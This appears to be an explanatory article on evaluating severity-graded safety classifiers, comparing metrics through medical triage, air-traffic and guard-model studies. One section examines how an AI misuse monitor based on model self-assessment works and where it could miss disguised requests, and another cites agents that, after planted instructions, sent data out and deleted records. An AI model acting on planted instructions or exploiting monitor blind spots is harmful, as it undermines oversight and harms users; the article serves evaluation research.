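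Das and colleagues suggest building the split into the classifier itself, although they haven't tested the idea:

Probability of a stage = (probability of a seizure) × (probability of that stage if there is a seizure)

They would also measure stage errors on true seizures only, because normal behavior doesn't belong on a scale of seizure severity.

For a safety classifier, the second factor can change whether a transcript should be flagged. Suppose a transcript has a 5% chance of being harmful. If any harm would certainly be level 1, the expected penalty under the invented matrix is 0.25 for grade 0 and 0.95 for grade 1, so the transcript should pass. But if any harm has a 20% chance of being critical and is otherwise level 1, the expected penalties are 1.20 for grade 0 and 0.99 for grade 1, so a human should read the transcript. A system that first applies a single detection cutoff, and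 estimates severity only for transcripts above it, can't distinguish these two cases.

### When a misgrade matters

A misgrade is harmless only if the reviewer reads the transcript in time to take every action the correct grade would have triggered. This condition can fail in several ways.

In the simplest case, the team never finishes its review queue. B gives a grade of 3 to 17 transcripts, 2 to 38 and 1 to 95. Reviewers start with the highest grades. If they have time for all 150 transcripts, they read all ten critical ones. If they have time for 50, they read 33 of the 38 graded 2 and find, on average, 2.6 of the three critical transcripts in that group. If they have time for only 17, they find none of those three, so a grade of 2 is no better for those transcripts than a 0.

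The wrong grade can also send a case to the wrong people or fail to trigger a block. If level 3 stops an AI agent immediately and level 2 only puts its transcript in a queue, then B lets three critical actions go ahead. A reviewer who opens the transcript the next morning can only report the damage. Review and blocking have separate thresholds, so the same error can be a misgrade for the review team and a miss for the automatic block.

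Hospitals also face this problem in triage. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that most emergency visits fall in the middle urgency categories, where a small change in grade can greatly change the waiting time.

All three LLMs in *IyawoBench v2.0* scored 100% on its lenient sensitivity, meaning that none gave any of the 100 emergencies the lowest grade, "treat here". Strict sensitivity requires the correct grade, "refer now". Two of the models still scored 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 23%. It graded the other 77 patients "refer today", which would mean coming back within 24 hours instead of going straight to hospital. The life-threatening conditions in the test include sepsis and bacterial meningitis, so that delay could be fatal.

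The benchmark's default cost matrix assigns a penalty of 20 to an emergency graded "treat here" (a miss) and 8 to one graded "refer today" (a misgrade). With those weights, the 77 misgrades carry the same total penalty as about 31 misses. Both weights are judgments, but asking for them separately is a good idea.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Medical triage has the closest thing to an established practice for scoring these errors. Researchers usually report under-triage and over-triage separately. Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent grade than they need, which can delay treatment. Over-triage means giving a grade that is too urgent, which fills emergency rooms with people who could have waited.

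Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 patients' questions about respiratory problems to three LLMs. Physicians graded the urgency of each answer on five levels, from going to the emergency department at once to staying at home, and compared it with the level an expert panel had set in advance. A third of the questions described emergencies.

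| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa for urgency | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Correct or acceptable urgency, emergencies | 84% | 72% | 62% |

Kappa falls by less than a tenth from the first model to the third, but the share of under-triaged emergencies nearly triples. A hospital that saw only the kappas might think the three models were practically interchangeable. The under-triage rates are based on small counts (four, eight and eleven of 50 emergencies), so the exact ratio is uncertain.

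The last two rows don't add up to 100% because they leave out 8%, 12% and 16% of the emergencies. The missing answers can't be over-triage, because no level is more urgent than an emergency. Under the study's categories, they either gave no explicit advice about when to seek care or were counted separately as severe under-triage. Either way, the patient got no clear instruction to go to hospital. Safety classifiers can fail similarly when they return an error or an unreadable answer, and a team should count a harmful item with no grade as a miss if nobody reads it.

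The definition of severe under-triage is also useful because it combines a measure of distance with a threshold rule. It covers advice that is two or more levels too low, as well as delayed or routine care for a patient who needs emergency assessment.

Under-triage is a broader term than "miss", though, and studies define it differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2%, and over-triage rates between 8% and 29%. According to the review, the 2% may partly reflect a stricter definition that counted only errors with potential for harm. In the study with the 17.2% rate, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found no case where patient safety had suffered. So a high under-triage rate can consist largely of misgrades that a stricter definition would leave out.

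A single agreement score is even less informative. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven LLMs with physicians on 39,375 real patients at a Greek university hospital. The best two reached a quadratic kappa of about 0.467 and chose the same triage level as the physicians for 61.7% of patients. Their kappa is far below those in the respiratory study, but the models, patients and reference grades all differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder real patients are to triage. The hospital can't tell from either number whether the models' mistakes would send sick people home or move healthy people to the front of the line.

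### Severity-weighted recall and its relatives

A team that wants one number for detection can let severe items count for more:

Severity-weighted recall = (sum over harmful levels of weight × items flagged) / (sum over harmful levels of weight × all items)

With weights of 1, 8 and 24 for levels 1 to 3, A scores 55 × 1 + 30 × 8 + 2 × 24 = 343 points out of a possible 60 × 1 + 30 × 8 + 10 × 24 = 540, or 0.64. B flags every harmful transcript, so it scores 1.00 whatever the weights are.

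| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (ordinary recall) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 1, 8, 24 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 5, 20, 100 (miss penalties in the invented matrix) | 0.57 | 1.00 |

As the weight on critical transcripts grows, A's score approaches 0.20, its recall on those transcripts alone.

The same measure has other names. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained classifiers to predict whether a simulated robot would fail within about five seconds. Straying from its path costs 1, nearly hitting an obstacle costs 5 and a collision costs 25. The paper's cost detection rate is:

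Cost detection rate = 1 − (total cost of missed failures) / (total cost of all failures)

This is severity-weighted recall with the costs as weights. When Ferzana weighted the training examples by cost, the rate for one simple classifier rose from 0.860 to 0.977, but its false-positive rate also rose from 14% to 33%. Neither formula includes false alarms, so a classifier can score higher just by flagging more. At matched false-positive rates, recall on the more serious failures was 0.986 against 0.984, and Ferzana concludes that most of the gain came from a more cautious cutoff. The main simulation produced no collisions, so it did not test the weight of 25.

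B's perfect score needs the same check, because B has about five times A's false-positive rate. A might catch more critical transcripts if the team lowered A's cutoff until it raised as many false alarms as B.

*IyawoBench v2.0* uses a formula that looks similar but behaves very differently:

Safety-adjusted accuracy = (sum over all levels of weight × items at exactly the right level) / (sum over all levels of weight × all items)

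The weights are 1, 2 and 4 for the benchmark's three levels of urgency. If we continue the doubling to 8 for a four-level scale, A scores 0.92 and B scores 0.88, so the "safety-adjusted" score is higher for the classifier that misses eight of ten critical transcripts. Part of the reason is that the 900 benign transcripts still make up most of the total weight. But A also leads without them, by 0.73 to 0.71, because the formula gives a critical transcript graded 2 no more credit than one graded 0, which is none.

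The benchmark's published results on its 200 cases imply a safety-adjusted accuracy of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. A program that answered "refer now" every time would score 0.71, because half of the cases are emergencies, which carry the highest weight.

### Partial credit for a misgrade

Severity-weighted recall gives a misgrade full credit, while safety-adjusted accuracy gives it none. A team can choose something in between by setting a credit g from 0 to 1:

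Score = (sum over harmful levels of weight × (correct grades + g × misgrades)) / (sum over harmful levels of weight × all items)

The value of g should be close to 1 if reviewers reliably correct the grade within minutes, and close to 0 if the wrong grade fails to trigger a block that the correct grade would have triggered.

| Credit for a misgrade | A, equal weights | B, equal weights | A, weights 1, 8, 24 | B, weights 1, 8, 24 |
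|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| g = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| g = 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, B overtakes A once g exceeds 0.48, so the choice depends on whether a misgraded transcript is worth about half as much as a correctly graded one. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, B is ahead for any g. The score still leaves out false alarms, so it has to appear next to a false-positive rate or precision.

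### How NOHARM chose 1:8:24

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 come from NOHARM, a medical benchmark introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026). It contains 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, with ten variants of each. Three physicians rated every action that an AI system might plausibly recommend, 4,249 in total, on a nine-point scale. A 9 means leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means taking the action could cause severe harm. Ratings of 8 and 2 mean the same for moderate harm, and 7 and 3 for mild harm.

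The benchmark's recall is the weighted share of appropriate actions that the system recommended. A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit, which corresponds to g = 0.5. A weighted precision penalizes systems for recommending harmful actions. The main score is the harmonic mean of this precision and the recall.

Wu and colleagues chose weights that kept the ranking of AI systems stable, rather than deriving them from estimates of how much patients suffer. They tried a grid of possible weights and took the lowest ones at which the rank correlation with the rankings at neighboring grid points reached 0.95. A slightly different choice would therefore hardly change the leaderboard, and it is harder to accuse them of picking weights to favor a particular system.

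But a stable ranking isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Very high weights tend to produce stable rankings because the severe items then almost entirely determine the ranking, and raising their weight further makes little difference. Taking the lowest stable weights at least limits this effect. Someone who thinks a death is a thousand times as bad as a rash would still have to recalculate the scores.

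The label "severe" also had to be unanimous. If one of the three physicians disagreed, the action dropped to moderate and its weight fell from 24 to 8. This protects the score from one overcautious rater, but the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study often disagreed about severe messages, so a safety team that copied the rule might give less weight to some of its most serious cases.

Across the main AI systems tested, recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Wu and colleagues caution that their automated grader was strict and often scored an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Even so, a test that checked only for dangerous advice would have missed most of the errors that counted as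 severe under the physicians' ratings.

### When the reference is another classifier

All of these scores require knowing the true level of each item. For live traffic, the true level is rarely known, and companies often compare one classifier with another. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for Claude. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how high a priority it should have for human review. It also reports whether it refused and explains its assessment in one sentence.

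The output therefore has a detection part and a severity part, although priority isn't quite the same as severity. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. Among the high-priority conversations, it flagged 94%.

Reporting the two numbers separately is much better than reporting only the first. They show that the disagreements were mostly about lower-priority conversations, which is what a team with limited reviewers would want. They also show that a check that uses little compute can reproduce most of the flags from one that uses more. Zhang and colleagues point out that the assessment adds little computation because the conversation is already in the model's cache when it starts.

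However, 94% is a rate of agreement with the stronger classifier, and the share of truly dangerous conversations that self-assessment catches could be higher or lower. Suppose there are 1,000 such conversations and the stronger classifier recognizes 800 of them as high-priority. Self-assessment flags 94% of those, or 752. It might flag none or all of the other 200, so its recall could be anywhere from about 75% to 95%.

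The lower end is more likely if both classifiers have the same blind spots, and there is some reason to expect that. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote the assessments that Anthropic used for training. Anthropic then rewarded Claude for, among other things, giving priority scores close to the stronger model's. A model trained on another model's labels can easily learn that model's mistakes, and a test against similar labels wouldn't reveal them.

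The comparison can also make self-assessment look worse than it is. If self-assessment catches a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the test counts that as a false positive. This is a practical concern, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between 78% and 94% is due to severity. A classifier may give high priority to blatantly harmful conversations, which are easier for any system to recognize. Both classifiers could give low priority to a well-disguised request for help with a serious attack, and a miss would then lower only the 78%.

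The 94% is a detection rate, so a conversation counts as caught even if self-assessment gives it a low priority, and that misgrade may matter. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. It also describes this as background monitoring, so a flag does not block the response. Grouping makes a single miss less important, since an account with three harmful conversations would have only about a 1% chance of avoiding every flag if each conversation had an independent 78% chance of being caught. But an attacker who finds a disguise that works will probably use it again, so the misses are unlikely to be independent.

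To estimate real recall, people would have to label a sample of conversations without seeing either classifier's verdict, and the sample would have to include conversations that neither classifier flagged.

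## How a high average can hide missed critical cases

Even when people have labeled every transcript correctly, a team can lose sight of the critical misses by averaging the results. Suppose the team gives each transcript partial credit for a close grade:

Credit = 1 − |assigned level − true level| / 3

A correct grade earns 1 credit, a grade one level off earns two-thirds, and a critical transcript graded 0 earns nothing. Classifier A's errors total 42 steps, so it loses 14 of 1,000 credits and scores 98.6%. B's errors total 78 steps, so it loses 26 credits and scores 97.4%. A's eight missed critical transcripts account for only 8 of its lost credits, or 0.8 percentage points. The ranking is the same as under mean absolute error, because the score is 1 minus a third of that error, but 98.6% looks much more reassuring than an error of 0.042.

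### The most that one level can cost

The average score is the sum, over all levels, of each level's prevalence times the average credit at that level. If a classifier's grades at one level go from perfect to as bad as possible and nothing else changes, the score falls by:

Largest loss from one level = prevalence of the level × (highest credit − lowest credit)

Critical transcripts make up 1% of the test, and credit for each transcript ranges from 0 to 1, so missing them all can lower a classifier's average by at most one percentage point. A classifier that graded all ten 0 and everything else perfectly would score 99.0%, higher than both A and B. If only one transcript in 10,000 were critical, it would score 99.99%. Requiring an average of 99% therefore can't rule out a classifier that misses every transcript at one level, unless that level makes up more than 1% of the test.

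*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) gives an example. Three LLM judges graded what AI agents did after attackers had planted instructions in their data. The scale runs from 0 to 6, and level 6 means a chain of escalating harmful actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record. Across 188 episodes, the judges' agreement with a rule-based program, measured by quadratic kappa, was 0.88, 0.90 and 0.97. Yet all three judges graded every true level-6 case as level 4. There were only three such cases, so under a partial-credit score with six steps, these errors would lower each judge's average by about half a percentage point.

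Under the credit formula, one missed critical transcript also loses as much credit as three one-step over-grades. Those could be three level-1 transcripts graded 2, which a reviewer would read anyway. Suppose a new version of B grades all ten critical transcripts 0, which loses 9 credits compared with the old version, but also corrects 28 of B's 50 false alarms, which gains 9.3. The average goes up, so a team that always releases the version with the higher average would release this one.

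### Why quadratic weights don't solve the problem

If the distance is squared, the credit becomes 1 − (distance / 3)². A one-step error then loses a ninth of a credit and a missed critical transcript still loses a full credit, so nine one-step errors now equal one critical miss. B now leads by 99.1% to 99.0%, but only because squaring reduces the penalty for smaller errors. A's eight critical misses still lower its score by only 0.8 points, because no error can lose more than one credit.

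The advantage disappears when critical cases become rarer. Suppose only two of the 1,000 transcripts are critical and 908 are benign. A grades both critical transcripts 0 and B grades both correctly, while their other errors stay the same. For quadratic kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

- A's squared errors add up to 18 + 2 × 9 = 36. Chance would produce 343.3, so A's kappa is 1 − 36 / 343.3 = 0.895.
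- B's squared errors add up to 75. Chance would produce 490.3, so B's kappa is 1 − 75 / 490.3 = 0.847.

A now misses every critical transcript and B misses none, yet A has the higher kappa. A also has the lower squared error, so the correction for chance doesn't explain its lead. Its squared error would still be lower with as many as six critical transcripts, even if it missed all of them (72 against B's 75).

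Any fixed exchange rate, including those in a penalty matrix, stops protecting the critical cases once they are rare enough. But under the invented matrix, B would have the lower total even with a single critical transcript (75 against 138). Someone chose the 100 in that matrix based on the harm, whereas the 9 is the square of the number of steps.

### Reporting each level, or giving each level equal weight

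The simplest remedy is to print recall by level next to the average. A flags 92% of level-1 transcripts, 100% of level 2 and 20% of level 3, so readers can see that it misses most critical cases despite its 98.6% average. The drawback is that four numbers don't produce a single ranking of classifiers, so someone has to decide how much each number matters. Level-3 recall also rests on little evidence. With ten critical transcripts, each one changes recall by ten points, and with two, by fifty. Reporting only the more stable average wouldn't improve the evidence about critical cases, so a team should print the count too ("2 of 10").

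Evaluators sometimes merge the top levels to get more cases. *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test of whether AI models recognise hazards in laboratories, reports under- and over-estimation rates for its top two levels combined. Ferzana's high-severity recall likewise combines near-misses and collisions. Merging gives a steadier number but can again hide missed critical cases. For example, A flags 32 of the 40 transcripts at levels 2 and 3, or 80%, which looks tolerable next to 20%.

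A level's recall also depends on whether unreadable answers count as wrong. *LABSHIELD* leaves them out of its rates, so a model that gives no valid grade to a severe case isn't penalized for under-estimating it. *Narratives Mislead* (2026), which tests LLMs on grading the severity of reported software flaws, gives accuracy both ways. It also shows that an average can make a model look worse than it usually is. Small models occasionally gave scores outside the 0-to-10 scale, and a few of these inflated the mean error. The study therefore compares models mainly by how often they cross one or two severity levels.

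Macro-averaging gives each level the same weight and still produces a single score. With the linear credit, A scores 78.4% and B scores 92.2%. Missing every case at one level can lower a plain average by at most that level's prevalence, but it can lower the macro-average by up to one divided by the number of levels, or 25 points here, however rare the level is.

Giving the critical level a fixed weight makes the score unstable when there are few critical transcripts. Each one is worth 2.5 points when there are ten and 12.5 when there are two. Taggart and colleagues note that the Gerrity score is also unstable when a category is rare. Collecting more critical cases reduces the instability without changing the level's total weight.

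### Minimums and caps

A team can also set minimum requirements. For example, it might consider only classifiers that flag at least 90% of critical transcripts and no more than 10% of benign ones, and then choose the one with the best average. B meets both requirements, but A does not. The limit on benign transcripts rules out a classifier that flags everything.

Critics object that a minimum doesn't reward improvement above or below it. A classifier that goes from 20% to 80% recall still fails, and improving one that already passes earns no credit. Taggart and colleagues describe the second problem in the Australian weather bureau's targets for fire warnings. An accurate forecaster will almost certainly meet them under a wide range of warning rules, and so has little incentive to find the best one. The targets are also harder to meet in regions where fires are rarer. If a safety team used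 the same minimum for two products, the one with less harmful traffic would need a better classifier to pass.

These objections mostly apply when the minimum is the only score. If the team publishes the recall itself and ranks the classifiers that pass by an average or a total penalty, readers can still see improvements. Luck is harder to remove. With ten critical transcripts, a classifier that catches 80% of such cases in the long run would pass the 90% minimum 38% of the time.

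A cap limits the total score after one severe error, however good the rest is. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses caps to grade LLMs that play patients so that trainees can practise mental health interviews. The simulated patient answers 25 questions and must not invent clinical facts. Its score for clinical grounding starts at 5 and cannot fall below 1. A minor error lowers the score by 0.8, a material one by 1.8 and a severe one by 3.0, and each further turn with an error lowers it by another 0.2. Only the worst error in a turn counts. Any severe error caps the score at 2.

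If the rubric scored every turn and took the average, one turn with a 2 among 24 perfect ones would give 4.88. The rubric is strict because it subtracts penalties from the total, so clean turns don't dilute them. The cap has almost no effect here, since 5 minus 3 is already 2. It changes the result only for a second item, on unsupported precision, where a severe error subtracts 2.5 points.

In the published scores, one LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave the four rival systems averages between 1.00 and 1.37 for clinical grounding, almost the lowest possible. The main drawback is that a system at that level could cut its severe errors from ten to three without changing its score. A second judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, gave the same four systems averages between 1.27 and 2.69 for the same conversations, so the scores depend heavily on which errors a judge confirms.

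With a cap, even one wrong label can decide the result. Suppose labelers mistakenly mark one in 1,000 benign transcripts as critical. With 900 benign transcripts, there is a 59% chance of at least one such mistake, and a classifier that correctly graded that transcript 0 would hit the cap. Having people recheck every apparent critical miss before applying the cap can catch these mistakes. This takes little work here, because A has only eight apparent critical misses and B has none. Zhang and colleagues include a similar step, in which a judge checks each alleged error a second time and sets undecidable ones aside for review, though both checks rely on an LLM.

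### Ranking by the worst errors

Another approach is to compare classifiers on their worst errors first and use lesser errors only to break ties. B misses no critical transcripts and A misses eight, so B ranks higher regardless of their lesser errors. *EPSM* (2025) takes a milder version of this approach. It scores how safely a self-driving car perceives its surroundings and gives extra weight to the worst case, because one dangerous misdetection can matter more than several good detections.

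Under a strict ranking of this kind, no number of less serious errors can outweigh one critical miss. A classifier with one critical miss and no false alarms would rank below one that flags all 1,000 transcripts, and one wrong label could reverse the order. The method works better for deciding which errors people should look at first than for choosing a classifier.

One compromise is a tail average such as the mean of the worst 5%, which is the average error among the 5% of items with the largest errors. Statisticians call this conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table gives these means for A and B, in levels.

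| Transcripts averaged | A, ten critical | B, ten critical | A, two critical | B, two critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.042 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| Worst 5% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Worst 1% | 2.60 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

A still does better on the mean of the worst 5% of transcripts. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) explains that when errors are rarer than the tail, the tail contains every error plus some perfect results, so its mean moves exactly with the ordinary mean. A makes errors on 2.6% of transcripts, so the mean of its worst 5% is just its total error divided by 50 instead of 1,000. With ten critical transcripts, B does better only if the tail is smaller than 4.2%, and with two, only if it is smaller than 2.4%. A team that uses the customary 5% can easily end up measuring a rescaled version of the ordinary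 mean it meant to replace.

Percentiles have a similar weakness. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures harm in an LLM's answers to 700 harmful prompts. It reports the share of answers that a moderation classifier rates above a cutoff, as well as percentiles of the harm probability up to the 99th. The percentiles show more than the share alone, but a percentile doesn't depend on how bad the cases beyond it are. A and B both have a 99th-percentile error of one level, because A's eight critical misses all lie beyond that percentile.

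*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses the mean of the worst 5% as its main measure of social harm for 11 LLMs on 901 sensitive prompts. The paper argues that averages understate the differences between models, but its results only weakly support this. Ranking the models by the tail mean instead of the overall mean changes the order of just one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose scores are close on both measures. The highest overall mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest tail mean is only 5 times the lowest. For these models, frequent harm and severe harm mostly went together. A tail measure adds more when the two don't go together, as with A.

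Their advice on using the measure is sensible, though. They recommend sorting models into tiers and excluding any whose tail risk exceeds a stated limit, rather than relying on exact ranks, because the uncertainty ranges of some neighbouring models overlap.

Estimating a tail takes many tests because most of them don't produce a severe failure. Bourigault and colleagues make this more efficient by testing individual steps of an AI workflow and running more tests on the steps that most affect the estimated tail. In six-step reviews of financial questions, the mean squared error of their estimates was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete runs. They warn that a short pilot can miss a rare but serious outcome, so that the step causing it gets too few tests. To reduce this risk, they also reserve some tests for steps that the workflow visits often.

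### Air traffic control

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ideas on air traffic control speech. They presented the work on October 24 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, according to Voss's *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss* (2026).

In the first test, eight LLMs extracted actions and details from 500 transcribed instructions. Ratings from 40 air traffic controllers helped to set the weights, from 0.2 for the name of a control unit to 1.0 for an altitude, runway or callsign. A linear score gives the weighted share of the details that the model got right. A geometric score multiplies instead of adding, so one serious error can ruin the total:

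Geometric score = 0.00001 ^ (missed share of the total weight)

If a model changes "flight level 240" to "flight level 250", the linear score is 0.68 and the geometric score is 0.02. If it changes "Singapore ground" to "Singapore tower", the scores are 0.92 and 0.39.

Controllers rated 200 outputs by how well they preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with ordinary F1. The choice of score can also change which model ranks lower. GPT-5.1 had a higher F1 than DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.720 against 0.667) but a lower geometric score (0.451 against 0.487).

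However, the geometric score can be too harsh. More than half of the 5,864 actions scored below 0.10, and in 61.1% of these cases the model had missed a single detail. The most common omission was a condition, such as "after passing RIVER", which has a weight of only 0.5. In an instruction with a callsign, an altitude and a condition, missing only the condition reduces the score to 0.10. Formatting also caused some low scores. The strongest models kept the number in more than 90% of the instructions with a numeric heading, but often attached it to the wrong part of the answer. Chang and colleagues report that changing the constant 0.00001 left their results the same, but it can change the score of an individual instruction. If a third of the weight is missing, using 0.001 instead would raise the score from 0.02 to 0.10.

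The second test is closer to severity grading. Models compared 1,000 instructions with the pilot's readback, in which the pilot repeats the instruction to confirm it, and graded any discrepancy as high, critical or extreme. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus had almost the same geometric score on the first test (0.338 and 0.343) and similar accuracy on severity (48.5% and 53.0%). But GPT-4o mini's under-grading rate was 45.9%, about nine times Qwen-Plus's 4.9%. A buyer who saw only the extraction and accuracy scores would have had no reason to expect this difference.

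Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B raised its accuracy on severity from 24.4% to 93.6%, but its under-grading rate also rose, from 3.1% to 8.0%. Chang and colleagues define that rate as a share of all 1,000 readbacks, which can't be right, because 93.6% accuracy leaves only 6.4% for all errors. The rate probably covers only the 700 readbacks that contained a discrepancy. In that case, under-grades rose from about 22 to 56, while all other errors, including unreadable answers, fell from about 734 to 8. The tuned model is far more useful overall, but most of its remaining errors are under-grades, which are the dangerous kind. In the two Qwen models they fine-tuned, under-grading fell along with total errors, so fine-tuning doesn't always increase under-grading.

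### Character errors

Programs that read text from images have the same problem on a smaller scale. Evaluators usually measure them by character error rate, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. Nguyen and Zang (2026) point out in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* that this metric gives the same weight to "strategicallv", which any reader can correct, as to misreading the agency name "AGFD" as "ACFD", which few would notice.

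An LLM judge rated how hard each error is for a reader to notice and repair, from 0 for a cosmetic change to 1 for a false text that looks correct. The score adds up these ratings instead of counting errors. In one 35-character line, six errors give an ordinary error rate of 0.171, but their ratings add up to only 1.90, which gives a weighted rate of 0.054.

The weighting is most useful for finding the worst errors. When Nguyen and Zang sorted about 85 single errors in each of three languages by severity, the top 10% accounted for 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that readers ranked worst. When the errors were sorted by the ordinary error rate, the figure was only 29% to 55%.

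Weighting also changes which outputs look bad. The researchers collected pairs of transcriptions that the two scores ranked in opposite orders and asked readers which was better. Readers agreed with the weighted score on 71% of the English pairs and 78% of the Chinese ones. They agreed with a normalized error rate, which ignores differences in spacing, punctuation and capitals, on 58% and 60%. In Vietnamese, these two measures did about equally well (79% and 80%). The percentages don't apply to ordinary comparisons because the researchers chose only pairs on which the scores disagreed.

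On whole transcriptions, the normalized rate matched readers' ratings as well as or slightly better than the weighted score. In English, its rank correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the weighted score. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend the normalized rate for scoring a transcription, and the weighted score for finding serious errors and choosing between close alternatives. The weighted score is still an average, and it can't exceed the ordinary error rate because it only reduces the weight of harmless errors. In a 1,000-character document, an undetectable one-digit error in a drug dose adds at most 0.001 to the score.

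## How published safety classifiers with severity levels are scored

A team choosing a safety classifier will want to know how often it treats the most severe items as harmless. One row of the confusion matrix would show this rate. The research projects BingoGuard, FlexGuard and SafeAtlas-VL trained classifiers to grade severity, but none of them publishes the matrix. Their other published numbers limit what the rate could be, in one case to quite a narrow range.

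### What the top level means

For BingoGuard, Yin and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of 11 topics. The rubrics draw on seven considerations, such as whether a response discusses, explains or encourages the harm, and whether the harm affects one person or many. In the privacy rubric, a level-1 response discusses data breaches to educate, and a level-2 response gives general information about methods. Level 3 adds detailed instructions, and level 4 adds endorsement and a workable plan that could harm a group or public order.

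The levels are comparable within a topic but barely comparable between topics. Level 4 covers the promotion of nuclear weapons under "weapon", insults against an identity group under "profanity", and song lyrics without a citation under "intellectual property". Recall at level 4 counts all three equally. The test set has 139 responses about weapons, 38 about intellectual property and 8 about profanity, so the milder topics don't dominate it.

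FlexBench, the test set for FlexGuard, has five severity tiers that depend largely on how specific and complete the content is. In Ding and colleagues' rubric for violent prompts, a prompt that expresses an intent to harm but mentions no method gets the middle tier. Asking about particular tools, times or places raises it to "high", and asking for a complete guide raises it to "extreme".

In SafeAtlas-VL, which covers images as well as text, the levels for requests and responses mostly reflect how much three existing guards agree. Wang and colleagues checked these levels against two datasets with yes-or-no labels. Among requests, the share labeled unsafe rose with each level, from 2.7% at the lowest to 21.1%, 55.8%, 84.7% and finally 96.5%. This is good evidence that the levels track the probability of harm, but not that they track its amount.

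### Who assigned the labels

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned an LLM to answer harmful requests. Chat models then rewrote each answer at four levels of severity, and human annotators kept only the rewrites that matched the rubric. The test set contains 988 of these. Several annotators independently graded 200 of them. Their agreement was 0.53 by Fleiss' kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, and 0.67 by ordinal Krippendorff's alpha, which gives less weight to disagreements between nearby levels. The higher alpha suggests many disagreements were between nearby levels. Because the annotators threw out rewrites that fitted their level poorly, the test set probably has a smaller share of borderline responses than real traffic.

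For FlexBench, an LLM proposed a category and tier for each item and gave a reason, and a person checked and corrected them. A second person reviewed the result, and a senior annotator settled any differences. This raised the annotation rate from about 25 items per hour to 90. The LLM and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so the reviewers weren't just approving its suggestions. Still, a suggested grade can sway the person who sees it, and if the LLM tends to under-grade certain severe items, some of those errors may survive review.

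The severity levels in SafeAtlas-VL's benchmark come from three guard models rather than from people. If all three miss a well-disguised request, the benchmark labels it "safe core", and a new classifier is scored as correct for calling it safe. Wang and colleagues later asked five people to grade 600 items. The original labels matched the most common human grade 52.5% of the time, while their largest classifier's predictions matched it 59.8% of the time. It is encouraging that the classifier agreed with people more often than the kind of label it was trained on did, but 8.3% of its grades were still two or more levels away from the human grade.

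### Misses at each level

BingoGuard's evaluation comes closest to what a safety team needs, because it reports the share of responses at each severity level that each guard flagged. The last column below shows the approximate number of misses, calculated from the level-4 rate.

| Guard | Flagged, all levels | Flagged, level 3 | Flagged, level 4 | Level-4 responses called safe (of 259) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
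| LlamaGuard2 | 52.3% | 73.4% | 65.6% | 89 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 58.6% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 64 |
| WildGuard | 65.2% | 86.0% | 83.4% | 43 |
| MD-Judge | 72.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 25 |
| ShieldGemma | 75.5% | 93.6% | 94.3% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 17 |
| BingoGuard | 79.4% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 9 |

LlamaGuard3 classified a quarter of the most severe (level-4) responses as safe. Both LlamaGuards and WildGuard caught a smaller share of responses at level 4 than at level 3, so the worst content is not necessarily the easiest to detect. Yin and colleagues suspect that training data with only yes-or-no labels covers parts of the severity range poorly. In one of their examples, MD-Judge gave a level-4 response that recited a white-supremacist slogan only a 0.26 probability of being unsafe.

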